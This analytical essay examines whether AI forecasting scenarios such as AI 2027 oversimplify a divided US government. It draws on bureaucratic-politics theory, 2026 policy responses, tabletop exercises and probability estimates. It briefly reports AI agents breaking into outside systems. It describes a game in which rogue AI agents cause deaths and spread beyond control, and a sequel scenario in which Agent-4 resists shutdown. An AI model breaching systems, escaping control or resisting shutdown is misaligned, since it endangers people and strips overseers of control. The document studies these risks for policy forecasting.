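The Texas pause, by contrast, gives the state no information about what a company is training, but it can delay a new data centre immediately. It would have little effect on OpenBrain in 2027, because the company's largest gain in computing power comes from taking over data centres that are already running. It would affect the plan in AI 2040 more, because that plan moves most American chips into licensed buildings, many of which would need new grid connections. The president would have to persuade state officials to approve those connections.

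## Whether a crisis makes Washington act as one

State legislators, senators and Commerce Department officials all obstructed the president's AI policies in 2025 and 2026, but mostly in disputes over money, trade and jurisdiction. AI 2027 and AI 2040, by contrast, describe emergencies. A defender of the single-actor assumption can argue that power moves to the president in an emergency, leaving agencies, Congress and the courts too little influence to change what happens. On this view, a scenario that omits them is somewhat less realistic but nearly as accurate.

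There are good reasons to believe this argument. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, counts more than a hundred statutory powers that a president can use after declaring an emergency. When a danger is secret and fast-moving, few people are involved, and the president has the most say in who they are. Legislators who normally resist the president may also hurry to help. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, both chambers of Congress authorized the use of military force with only one vote against. The argument can hold even if officials disagree, as long as their disagreements stop affecting what the government does.

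### How much a president controls

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, made the classic case for the president's power a year after Allison's book came out. He thought Allison had made the president look like one player among several, even though the president picks most of the others. Department heads usually share the president's outlook, and he dismisses them if they disagree with him for too long. He decides who may speak to him. He can reward an agency with money and new tasks, or damage its morale by ignoring it, as Nixon did to the State Department during his opening to China. Agencies make policy by themselves only on issues the president does not value enough to pay attention to.

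Krasner found good examples in the Cuban missile crisis. After a missile shot down an American spy plane on 27 October 1962, Kennedy's committee decided to bomb an anti-aircraft base, but Kennedy overruled it. He had rejected diplomacy and inaction from the outset, although he knew that the Soviet missiles in Cuba did not dramatically alter the strategic balance. Krasner considered that early choice the most important decision of the crisis and thought a president with different values could have chosen differently.

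Robert Art (1973), in *Bureaucratic Politics and American Foreign Policy*, emphasized two influences that operate before officials start to bargain: the similar assumptions that people of one generation tend to bring to office, and presidents' attention to domestic politics. Robert Kennedy's comparison of an air strike with Pearl Harbor illustrates the influence of shared assumptions, and the elections due in November 1962 illustrate that of domestic politics. If Art is right, a forecaster should study the president's convictions and electoral concerns before listing agencies.

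Other critics doubted that Allison's models could be tested. Bendor and Hammond argued in 1992 that he had specified each one too loosely. His rational actor model left out much of what rational choice theorists study, such as uncertainty and an opponent's strategic reactions. His organizational model assumed that simple routines produce simple, predictable behaviour, which is often false. His bureaucratic politics model included so many factors that nobody could say what it predicted, and it neglected the executive branch's hierarchy. The Air Force's withdrawn letter about Anthropic fits both the organizational and bureaucratic politics models, so it doesn't help test one against the other.

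Edward Rhodes's *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (1994) tested whether officials favour their own part of an organization. US Navy officers belong to rival communities of aviators, submariners and surface sailors. If officers favour their own community, the navy's spending should shift towards aircraft when an aviator becomes its top admiral, and towards submarines when a submariner does. Rhodes found that the admiral's community predicted spending poorly, and that the navy's ideas about how it would fight a war explained more.

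This result is awkward for Halperin, who expected his rule to work best on budgets and weapons, but it comes from a test of a narrow version of the rule. An aviator who takes charge of the whole navy has a new job, and the rule could equally predict that he will now defend the navy against the Air Force.

### What survives the criticism

Allison and Zelikow replied in their 1999 edition that critics had read the rule too strictly. They meant that an official's stand "depends" on where he sits in the sense that his job substantially affects his stand, but doesn't always determine it. This reading is sensible and fits Bessent's concern for the banks in 2026. But it makes the rule harder to disprove, which was part of Bendor and Hammond's complaint.

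In *The Organizational Process and Bureaucratic Politics Paradigms* (1992), David Welch agreed that officials' jobs predict their preferences badly. He also concluded from later evidence on the 1962 Cuban missile crisis that leaders could override organizational routines more easily than Allison had thought. He still considered these routines a more promising subject for research than bargaining among officials.

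More recent work has moved from what officials want to what they know. In *Informing the Leader* (2022), Robert Schub used text analysis on thousands of documents from American Cold War crises and found that advisers' jobs affected the kind of information they gave. Diplomats told presidents more about an adversary's politics, for example, while defence officials concentrated on military matters. An agency can therefore influence a president even when he decides alone. If anything, a shorter crisis strengthens this influence, because he has less time to ask someone else.

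Krasner similarly concedes that a president who is short of time may have to take the options his agencies already have, which he could otherwise have amended. Kennedy first heard about the air strike in the Air Force's oversized version. This is close to the opposite of what the defence needs, because although a crisis leaves the president with fewer rivals for the decision, it also ties him more closely to plans that others wrote earlier.

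Krasner's second concession is that Allison is more convincing about how decisions are carried out. Kennedy spent nearly all his time on the crisis and personally followed the movements of individual ships. Even so, the Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before he and his advisers knew it had made contact with them, and an American spy plane strayed over Siberia. Krasner concludes that the risks were greater than the president knew.

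Courts don't always defer to the president in an emergency either. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to seize them. The merger of AI companies in AI 2027 would raise a similar question if even one owner sued.

### Washington after the incidents of July 2026

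In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into outside computer systems, and other incidents followed. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), an AFP report, describes growing pressure on lawmakers from voters who already feared for their jobs. These months test the defence because a shock had happened and the president was free to respond as he liked.

| Date (2026) | Who acted | What they did | Legal basis |
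|---|---|---|---|
| By 5 August | White House staff and AI companies | Worked together on safety measures that they kept secret | Cooperation, with no known order behind it |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley | Opened a probe of OpenAI | Congress's power to investigate |
| 29 September | President Trump | Ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | His authority over the executive branch |
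| 29 September | Trump and several AI companies | Signed an accord on reviewing the companies' work | None; the accord is voluntary |
| By 30 September | FTC | Was investigating AI companies | Its own statutory powers |
| 4 October | Trump | Announced a "Super Intelligence Force" | His power to organize his own advisers |
| 15 October | The Super Intelligence Force | Adopted a charter and commissioned a report on risks | The same |
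| 5 November | Justice Department | Announced a task force of its own | The attorney general's authority over the department |

The White House began by talking to the companies. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by early August lawmakers were attacking this approach as "ad-hoc", while the companies suggested ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts. Senator Hawley, a Republican, then began his own investigation (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*), for which he did not need the president's agreement.

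The FTC's inquiry is weaker evidence of a response to the shock. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July breach. The agency may still have broadened the inquiry after the disclosure.

Trump's most direct command that autumn was his order of 29 September, which required the executive branch to use the new term "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The Justice Department was using it in an internal memo two weeks later. The White Rabbit Report's *The Task Force Is Real* (2026), a personal newsletter that summarizes the order and the memo, notes that the term still means whatever Congress had already defined as artificial intelligence. So the agencies complied quickly and almost literally, but with a change of vocabulary that required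 little effort and changed nobody's powers.

The accord depended on the companies' consent. The companies will submit their work to internal and external reviews under the accord, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. If a company breaks a promise, the government has to persuade it to comply or find a law to use against it.

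### The authority of the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead the Super Intelligence Force and coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and others. Trump had said in September that he would model the force on the Space Force, an armed service with its own budget and personnel, which Congress created by statute in 2019. The Super Intelligence Force, by contrast, is a committee that he announced in a social media post.

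The three vice chairs all have other jobs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC, Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael is the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the memo against it. Vance, Hegseth and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government. The force reports to Trump and Wiles.

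The force's reported charter gives it 120 days to write a report on AI risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation. It can recommend new laws, and it may consider requiring AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and safeguard failures. This account comes from UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, which relays other outlets' reporting and adds that the White House had released no official details of the force's powers. California had enacted a similar rule a year earlier, which requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents.

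Neither UA.News nor Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* mentions a staff or a budget. The force could borrow people from its members' departments, as White House committees often do. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that at its first meeting, on 15 October, the force gave its first large task, a risk report, to the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use" (civilian and military) applications, and the control of AI models. Sacks, who argued against the May order, co-chairs that council, but he may have changed his mind since. By September he was backing the idea of a slowdown and telling AI executives that they didn't need anyone's permission to start one.

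Clayton told CNBC the next day that the force had set out "a protocol and path for making sure those Accords are implemented", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). He expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and he has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Both regulators can examine and punish firms. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions while Clayton chaired it. Nothing in the force's reported charter gives it similar power.

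In his main job, Clayton oversees the national intelligence programme and advises the president on threats, which makes it easier for him to learn what AI systems can do in foreign hands. He has less control than his title suggests, because most intelligence agencies also belong to a department with its own secretary. The NSA, for example, is part of Hegseth's. Ferguson can investigate a company and Michael can influence what the Pentagon buys, but both could do so before joining the force.

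Having these officials on one committee might still make them more consistent. Anthropic is an early test because it signed the September accord, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), so the body Michael vice-chairs now works with the company as a partner. In November he was still publicly defending the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic. Krasner would blame Trump rather than the bureaucracy for this inconsistency, since he thought agencies work at cross purposes when a president fails to assert control.

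In a memo of 13 October, two days before Clayton's group first met, the Justice Department set up its own task force to coordinate its AI cases, recommend priorities and serve as the main contact with that group. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) dates the public announcement to 5 November and names two subordinates of Attorney General Todd Blanche as the task force's leaders. The June executive order had already directed the attorney general to prioritize crimes committed with AI, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

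The new task force absorbed the one that Pam Bondi had created in January to sue states over their AI laws. The department kept its prosecutors and lawsuits under its own officials and gave Clayton a contact point. Allison's organizational model would predict this arrangement, although a department that wanted to help Clayton would also need a contact point.

Congress was barely involved. Politico reported that several influential Republican senators had not heard about the plan before the announcement. Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote an AI bill with Jay Obernolte, said the force lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorization. The force's 120-day term ends in mid-February 2027 unless the administration extends it. By then Democrats will control both chambers, and Congress will have good reasons to investigate the force before considering the legislation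 it recommends.

### Expertise, authority and access to the president

The US–China AI dialogue shows the same division in more detail. Beijing announced the dialogue as an outcome of the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi. On 25 September, after the two leaders met again, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Talks with a foreign leader should be the part of AI policy most likely to belong to the president alone.

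Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing written before the July incidents, argues that the two leaders' support will not be enough. The talks need people who can test AI models, review their effect on national security, weigh the interests of industry, negotiate with foreigners and get a decision from the top, and in Washington these people work in different places. The briefing calls the main problem an "expertise-authority gap": the officials who understand advanced models best can rarely order anyone to do anything, while those with power cannot evaluate a model.

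The table applies this idea to the bodies most involved. The first four rows mainly follow the Asia Society, and the last uses the reports about the charter.

| Body | Expertise | Authority | Access to the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | The government's largest group of specialists in testing advanced models | It can only recommend, and companies submit models voluntarily | Weak |
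| NSA | Classified work on attacking and defending networks | Its director decides which models the June order covers | Indirect, because it belongs to the Pentagon |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Network defence and ransomware | It coordinates other agencies | It is part of the White House, but has less influence than the Treasury |
| Treasury | A small staff with little history in AI policy | It leads the trade talks that produced the dialogue | Strong, through Bessent |
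| Super Intelligence Force | Whatever its members' agencies provide | It can recommend | Direct |

CAISI's political weakness was obvious before the summer. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models while agencies put the executive order into effect. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let the centre test their models, and the Asia Society thinks serious talks with China would have to include it.

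The Energy Department also has expertise that the cyber agencies lack. Since April 2024, its nuclear weapons agency and national laboratories have tested, in a Top Secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The agency's stop-work orders to Anthropic in early 2026 may have interrupted this testing. The State Department's arms control bureau would be a natural choice to handle a treaty, but its methods may not suit an agreement about when private companies can release software.

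The description of the Treasury is perhaps a little harsh. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* says the department has an office that shares information about cyber threats with the financial industry and coordinates its response to incidents. That experience is useful for the software-security work the June order gave the department, though it is very different from testing whether a model will follow its operators' instructions.

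An earlier attempt at talks supports the Asia Society's warning. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the National Security Council and a State Department envoy led the American side. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not outlast the Biden administration. The Asia Society mainly blames the reliance on generalist diplomats, who had neither technical capacity nor authority over advanced models. That explanation may be incomplete, since a new president of the other party could have ended better-staffed talks too.

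China has a similar difficulty. Its foreign ministry can negotiate, but it cannot direct the internet regulator, the economic planners or the army. So even if Trump and Xi reached an agreement, officials in both countries would still argue about who should test the models and who may see the results. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, however, the two countries begin replacing their AI chips as soon as their leaders agree.

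### More power at the top and more people below

The events of 2026 moved the discussion closer to the president and brought in more actors. Before July, officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber director's office were competing over AI. By November there was also a committee reporting to Trump and Wiles, a Justice Department task force, a Senate probe and an FTC inquiry. None of the older offices is known to have lost a legal power to Clayton.

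Krasner's argument explains the content of the response well. Trump had brushed aside many of the warnings and called fears about AI a "hoax". He prioritized economic growth and the lead over China, and Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". The government produced an accord and a committee, roughly what a president with these priorities would want, and nobody pushed him into binding rules. Blaming a slow bureaucracy for a mild response that the president preferred would be wrong, and it is the kind of excuse Krasner worried about.

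The defence of the single-actor assumption also requires the rest of the government to become unimportant. Hawley and the FTC could investigate without a presidential decision, and the NSA and the Treasury kept the roles they received in June. The president's preference was enough to prevent strict federal rules, but it did not give him a department that could test every model and enforce the accord.

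A defender can fairly reply that these months were not much of an emergency. Trump never treated them as one, and more than two months passed between the first incident and the accord. A disaster that killed many people might get his full attention and make Congress far more willing to act, and nothing that happened in 2026 rules this out.

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone, may be the best available guide to such a case. It shows that the government can act quickly and drastically when a department already has the power and the company complies. A president who wanted to stop a dangerous AI project could probably use a similar order. He would then need people who could tell whether the project had stopped and what the model could do. The government's best candidates work at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce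 Department, but the reported members of the Super Intelligence Force include nobody from that department.

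## How a scenario can represent a divided government

A scenario writer who wants to represent a divided government has to choose which offices to include and then work out what each would do. Many writers use tabletop exercises for this, because players with different roles will argue with one another, so the writer doesn't have to invent every side.

### Who played the government in AI 2027's exercises

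About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*, though AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives that number as more than a dozen and the total number of games run as over 30. Past players include researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists. A game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. The project chose that point because it thinks major government intervention is unlikely earlier, but expects governments to consider extreme moves afterwards.

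In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing in one of these games. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. The players acting as the president and his chief of staff sat opposite Adler, and one person played the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI system and rolled dice to learn what values it had. Each round took 30 minutes and covered a few months of the story.

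Adler mentions no other American officials. There may have been some, but the 8 to 14 players also have to cover the companies, China and the AI, which leaves little room for a commerce secretary, a senator or a judge. The format is good at testing how a president bargains with a company or a rival state. Players have also surprised the organizers, sometimes playing governments that are "asleep at the wheel" and let the leading company take power. But half an hour is too short to play out how four departments and a court respond to an order. The limited set of roles may partly explain why *AI 2027* centres on the president.

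Later versions of the game have varied the government's competence instead of its structure. A player in two of them reports that in one, the American executive was much more worried about AI, and more capable, than the organizers expect. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had those qualities, and the AIs won easily. Both versions treat competence as a property of a whole government, much as *AI 2040* does when it assumes that America is wise.

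### Exercises with more officials

A game from RAND, a policy research organization, includes more of the cabinet. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of the game, which is about a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. At first nobody knows who carried out the attack. A week later in the story, the players learn that it was AI agents outside anyone's control, which have spread around the world.

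The players represent the interests of their assigned posts but may depart from them. They disagreed most about who was responsible for the attack, because they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if it was China, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if it was a rogue AI. All four groups also doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable robots, vehicles and control systems on a large scale. The government would need help from the companies that make and run them, and the players did not know what procedure to use to get it.

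That doubt is about organizations, and a story that goes straight from the president's order to the shutdown would leave it out. But the game doesn't test it. The players discuss options that their imaginary staffs are supposed to have prepared but that the designers wrote, and the game ends with a recommendation to the president that nobody has to carry out.

The players' backgrounds also matter. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the same game. In the other three games, most players were analysts imagining what a cabinet secretary would do, who didn't have to answer to a department's staff or its allies in Congress. This is a bigger problem for forecasters who use the results than for RAND. Rich Girven of RAND describes the games' aim as preparedness rather than prediction, and a list of missing capabilities is useful even if the players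 behave differently from real officials.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a game about Chinese AGI in which participants played separate bodies, including the CIA and the State Department, and had to work with incomplete information. This design better reflects Schub's finding that an adviser's job affects what a president hears.

The largest cast was in five exercises that were not about AI. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, a forum post, quotes the Brennan Center's description of them. They were held before the 2024 election and examined how lawful resistance might limit abuses of power by a re-elected Trump. The roles played by the 175 participants included cabinet secretaries, agency chiefs, military officers, members of Congress, judges, and state and local officials. Many participants had held such posts, among them former governors,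 generals and state attorneys general. A game with this cast could test the merger of AI companies in *AI 2027*, because some players would have the job of resisting it, but it would need about 35 people per session, roughly three times as many as the AI Futures game.

### Branches, and a sequel with rival companies

A branching scenario shows how much depends on one event by following both outcomes. *AI 2027* branches at the Oversight Committee's vote on Agent-4. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* gives each of its scenarios two endings, including one called "Plateau", in which AI hits technical limits and settles into narrow uses.

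A writer can branch a scenario on how a decision is carried out as easily as on the decision itself. Suppose the president orders the merger of the AI companies. In one branch, everyone sells. In the other, a bank that lent money for a data centre sues, and a judge freezes the sale for three weeks. Both branches have the same president, technology and order, so any difference between the endings comes from how people carried out the order. AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for high-quality alternative scenarios, and the offer did not limit them to changes in the technology.

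In early 2026, a researcher working with the AI Futures team wrote a sequel that relaxes a different assumption. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it. The researcher also has Agent-4 resist being shut down, but keeps the other changes small so that readers can tell which changes matter.

More institutions take part than in *AI 2027*. After a NeuroMorph model's faulty software update kills four hospital patients, Congress requires AI companies to give the Energy Department their most advanced models for testing and provides $1.5 billion for safety research. The Energy Department later supervises tests of Agent-4 and its rival Elara-3, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation helps judge the ambiguous results.

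But once the government has decided something, it is no more divided than in *AI 2027*. Federal leaders are briefly "conflicted" about the test results, then the White House decides and the president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. He then uses the DPA to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. In *AI 2027*, the losing companies at least receive concessions and places in the joint project. In the sequel, the company that led the race a month earlier loses most of its computers, and the story mentions no lawsuit. The sequel lists a somewhat more competent government among its minor changes from *AI 2027*. It drops the single-company assumption but keeps, and slightly strengthens, the assumption that presidential orders take effect.

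### Counting consents

Probabilities can show roughly what a scenario gains or loses by treating the government as one actor. The numbers in the table are illustrative, not estimates for any real policy.

| Assumption | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An action needs five consents, each 80 percent likely and independent of the others | 0.8^5 | 33% |
| As above, but there is a 50 percent chance that the president secures all five | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.33 | 66% |
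| Any of five agencies can act alone, each with an independent 20 percent chance of doing so | 1 − 0.8^5 | 67% |
| As above, but there is a 50 percent chance that the president holds all five back | 0.5 × 0.67 | 34% |

If a plan needs the agreement of a single actor who has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, it goes ahead 80 percent of the time. If it needs five people to agree, each deciding independently with the same 80 percent chance, it goes ahead only about a third of the time. If it needs ten, the chance falls to 11 percent.

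The third row shows the opposite effect. A single actor with a 20 percent chance of intervening in an AI company would usually leave it alone. If five agencies each have that chance and none needs permission, at least one will probably intervene. Division therefore makes isolated interventions more likely, although it makes joint programmes less likely. Something similar happened in 2025 and 2026. Congress passed no law overriding state AI rules, but the Commerce Department, the FTC, a Republican senator and several state attorneys general each took action against an AI company.

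In the second and fourth rows, a strong president makes joint programmes more likely and isolated interventions rarer, so the government behaves more like one actor. Krasner would expect such a president's chance of success to be well above 50 percent on issues the president cares about. The chance would be much lower for an intervention by a state or an opposition-led committee.

The 66 percent figure combines two effects. A president who might secure every consent makes each one more likely, at 90 percent instead of 80, and also makes the consents more likely to be given or refused together. To isolate the second effect, suppose each consent is certain in the half of cases where the president succeeds, and 60 percent likely in the other half. Each consent is still 80 percent likely overall, but the chance of getting all five is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6^5, or 54 percent. So a president who does not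 make people any more willing on average can still help a joint programme considerably by making them more likely to consent together.

### The merger in AI 2027

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the president needs the chiefs of five rival companies to give up their AGI projects without suing. If each has an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing, the merger has about a one-in-three chance of going through uncontested.

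Their choices would not be fully independent. The president negotiates with all of them, and a chief executive who would refuse if deciding alone may prefer to join the project once the other four have accepted. This could raise the chance towards 66 percent or beyond. But refusals can also spread. If one company wins an early court ruling, the others have a reason to stop selling.

Some of the merger's benefits would also survive a refusal. The merger is meant to raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent. If the five companies contributed equally, each would add six percentage points, so OpenBrain would still have 44 percent without one of them, compared with DeepCent's 10. Requiring unanimous consent is therefore too strict for the race with China, and the chance that at least four of the five agree is 74 percent. The requirement suits the merger's other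 purpose, ending the rival AGI projects, better, because one company that refused could keep building the technology the president was trying to control.

A chief executive's agreement doesn't bind every shareholder and lender, though. If each of the five companies has a 20 percent chance of being sued by a shareholder or lender, the chance of at least one suit is 67 percent. If half of those suits lead a judge to issue a temporary order, the chance of at least one order is 41 percent. These numbers are guesses too. *AI 2027* effectively sets the figure at zero, which is a less plausible guess for a forced sale of data centres at nominal prices.

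### What a three-week injunction would cost

The faster the technology is moving, the more progress a temporary order can delay. In September 2027, Agent-4 allows OpenBrain to make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, meaning the improvements in training methods that would take a year without AI assistance. A three-week injunction therefore spans about three years of such progress.

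Overall AI progress would be slower. *AI 2027* attributes about half of it to better methods and the other half to growing computing power, which the AI researchers do not speed up. Three weeks would then bring roughly a year and a half of overall progress.

Critics who think that *AI 2027* neglects legal obstacles have a strong argument that a routine lawsuit could erase much of the advantage on which the hopeful slowdown ending depends. In that ending, OpenBrain needs other companies' data centres to regain its lead. If an injunction stopped the transfer, DeepCent could keep working because an American court's order would not bind it. At the pace *AI 2027* gives it in August, ten times the human rate, DeepCent would make another 30 weeks of algorithmic progress during a three-week delay.

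The same arithmetic supports footnote 48's argument that Congress and the courts are too slow to control OpenBrain. Three weeks is quick for a contested hearing, but the judge would be ruling on evidence about a system that was already years out of date. A congressional committee that took two months to write a bill would be even further behind. Both institutions can still interrupt a project, but they are too slow to direct it.

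The effect of a court order also depends on what it stops. If the court barred OpenBrain from using Agent-4, the company would lose up to three years of progress, more than it loses to the subpoenas in the story. An order blocking only the merger would leave Agent-4 running, unless the company had already shut it down.

The argument in footnote 48 is weaker if its standard of speed also applies to the executive branch. The table converts some real delays at the September 2027 rate.

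| Real event | Length | Algorithmic progress at a year per week |
|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Department bans foreign use of Anthropic's newest models, then withdraws the ban (2026) | 18 days | 2.6 years |
| A court suspends Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products (2026) | 27 days | 3.9 years |
| Commerce writes a rule to carry out Trump's decision on H200 sales (2025–26) | 36 days | 5.1 years |
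| The Supreme Court rules against Truman's seizure of the steel mills (1952) | 55 days | 7.9 years |
| Agencies design the framework for reviewing AI models, under Trump's June order (2026) | 60 days allowed | 8.6 years |

The longer figures are unrealistic as forecasts, because *AI 2027* predicts that progress of this kind will soon run into limits. They can still be used to compare the departments with the courts, and the departments were not clearly faster. A president could speed up his departments in an emergency, but judges can also act faster. His advantage is that he can sometimes act by letter under an existing power, as Commerce did in June 2026. A scenario that relies on the president's speed should therefore name the power he would use.

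### Scenario scrutiny

In 2025 the AI Futures Project proposed that anyone with a policy for making advanced AI go well should describe a concrete future in which the policy exists and check whether it helps. It calls this scenario scrutiny. One of its examples is a law that makes AI developers strictly liable for harm they cause. In a story like *AI 2027*, the law might prevent some risky public releases. But it would do little about a misaligned AI that a developer uses internally, because after an AI takeover nobody would be left to enforce it. The law might work better if the main danger were people misusing AI, since the courts would still exist afterwards.

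The proposal includes a test of whether the world in the story is "in equilibrium", meaning that each major actor has an incentive to behave as described. One reader objected that policy analysts should not apply rational actor theory to a country unless it has consistently behaved as the theory predicts. In the reader's example, Xi Jinping goes on national television and insults Trump's efforts to develop AI. The two countries' incentives stay the same, but American policy changes a great deal.

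The project replied that the test is only a sanity check. A plan that works only if a major actor behaves against its own incentives should lose some credibility, but its author can still argue that the actor will behave that way. This is a sensible answer to the objection about Trump's temperament. A writer who thinks the president will react angrily to an insult can include that reaction in the story, along with the evidence for expecting it.

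The people in a divided government may each follow clear incentives and still produce a policy that none of them wanted. For example, asking what "the United States" had an incentive to do would not have predicted the months of delay over chip diversion controls in 2026. Scenario scrutiny could handle such cases by applying the equilibrium test to each person whose consent the policy needs.

The merger in *AI 2027* raises the question of how a bank would respond if its loan were secured by one of the data centres. The bank gains nothing when the borrower's chief executive gets a seat in a joint project, and a token price for the data centre would not repay the loan. The bank would sue unless OpenBrain took over the debt or the government guaranteed it. *AI 2027* could add a guarantee in one sentence, but it would then have to specify who had the authority to spend the money.

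Another reader of the same proposal comments that every concrete scenario contains implicit assumptions about who may act, who can override them, and who will comply without being forced. The reader suggests that writers state these assumptions openly, including what each person stands to lose by acting.

### How much detail is worth adding

Every office added to a scenario requires another guess. If a writer adds ten details about Washington, each with an independent 70 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is under 3 percent. The story also becomes longer and harder to follow. A scenario with forty officials would be open to Bendor and Hammond's complaint that Allison's bureaucratic politics model includes too many variables.

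Readers may also take details as firm predictions. *AI 2027* added a note in November 2025 explaining that the exact arrival date of AGI was unknown, and that 2027 had been its most likely year rather than its median forecast. If readers can misunderstand a date in the title, they could easily treat a fictional Commerce Department rule as a confident claim about that department.

A scenario that leaves an institution out still makes a guess about what that institution will do. If nobody sues in the story, the scenario assumes that nobody will, and readers are less likely to question the assumption because it is unstated. AI 2027 gives a similar reason for describing one of many possible futures in detail, which is that other people can then dispute particular claims and judge later who was right. Its account of Agent-4's training can be criticized in this way, but much of its account of Washington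 is harder to check because it doesn't name the legal power or the office involved.

The institutional detail should also be no more precise than the rest of the forecast. AI 2027 says that AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in its story. If it is five times slower, about seven months of algorithmic progress would occur during a three-week injunction, instead of three years. When the pace is this uncertain, there is little point in modelling exactly how long a hearing would take, but it is still useful to know whether one could happen at all.

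A reasonable compromise is to add detail only where a refusal or delay would change the ending. The race ending needs very little extra detail, but the merger needs much more. The author could name the legal power, list the people who must agree, estimate the delay and write one short branch in which someone refuses. A few paragraphs would be enough, and the wiretaps, job training programmes and most of the meetings could stay as they are.

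A scenario could isolate the effect of a divided government by following the sequel's rule of changing only a few assumptions at a time. It could keep the technology, the companies and the president of *AI 2027* and change only whether other people carry out his orders. This would show whether divisions in Washington affect who ends up in control of the AI, or only how long it takes to reach the same result. Nobody on the AI Futures team seems to have published such a version.
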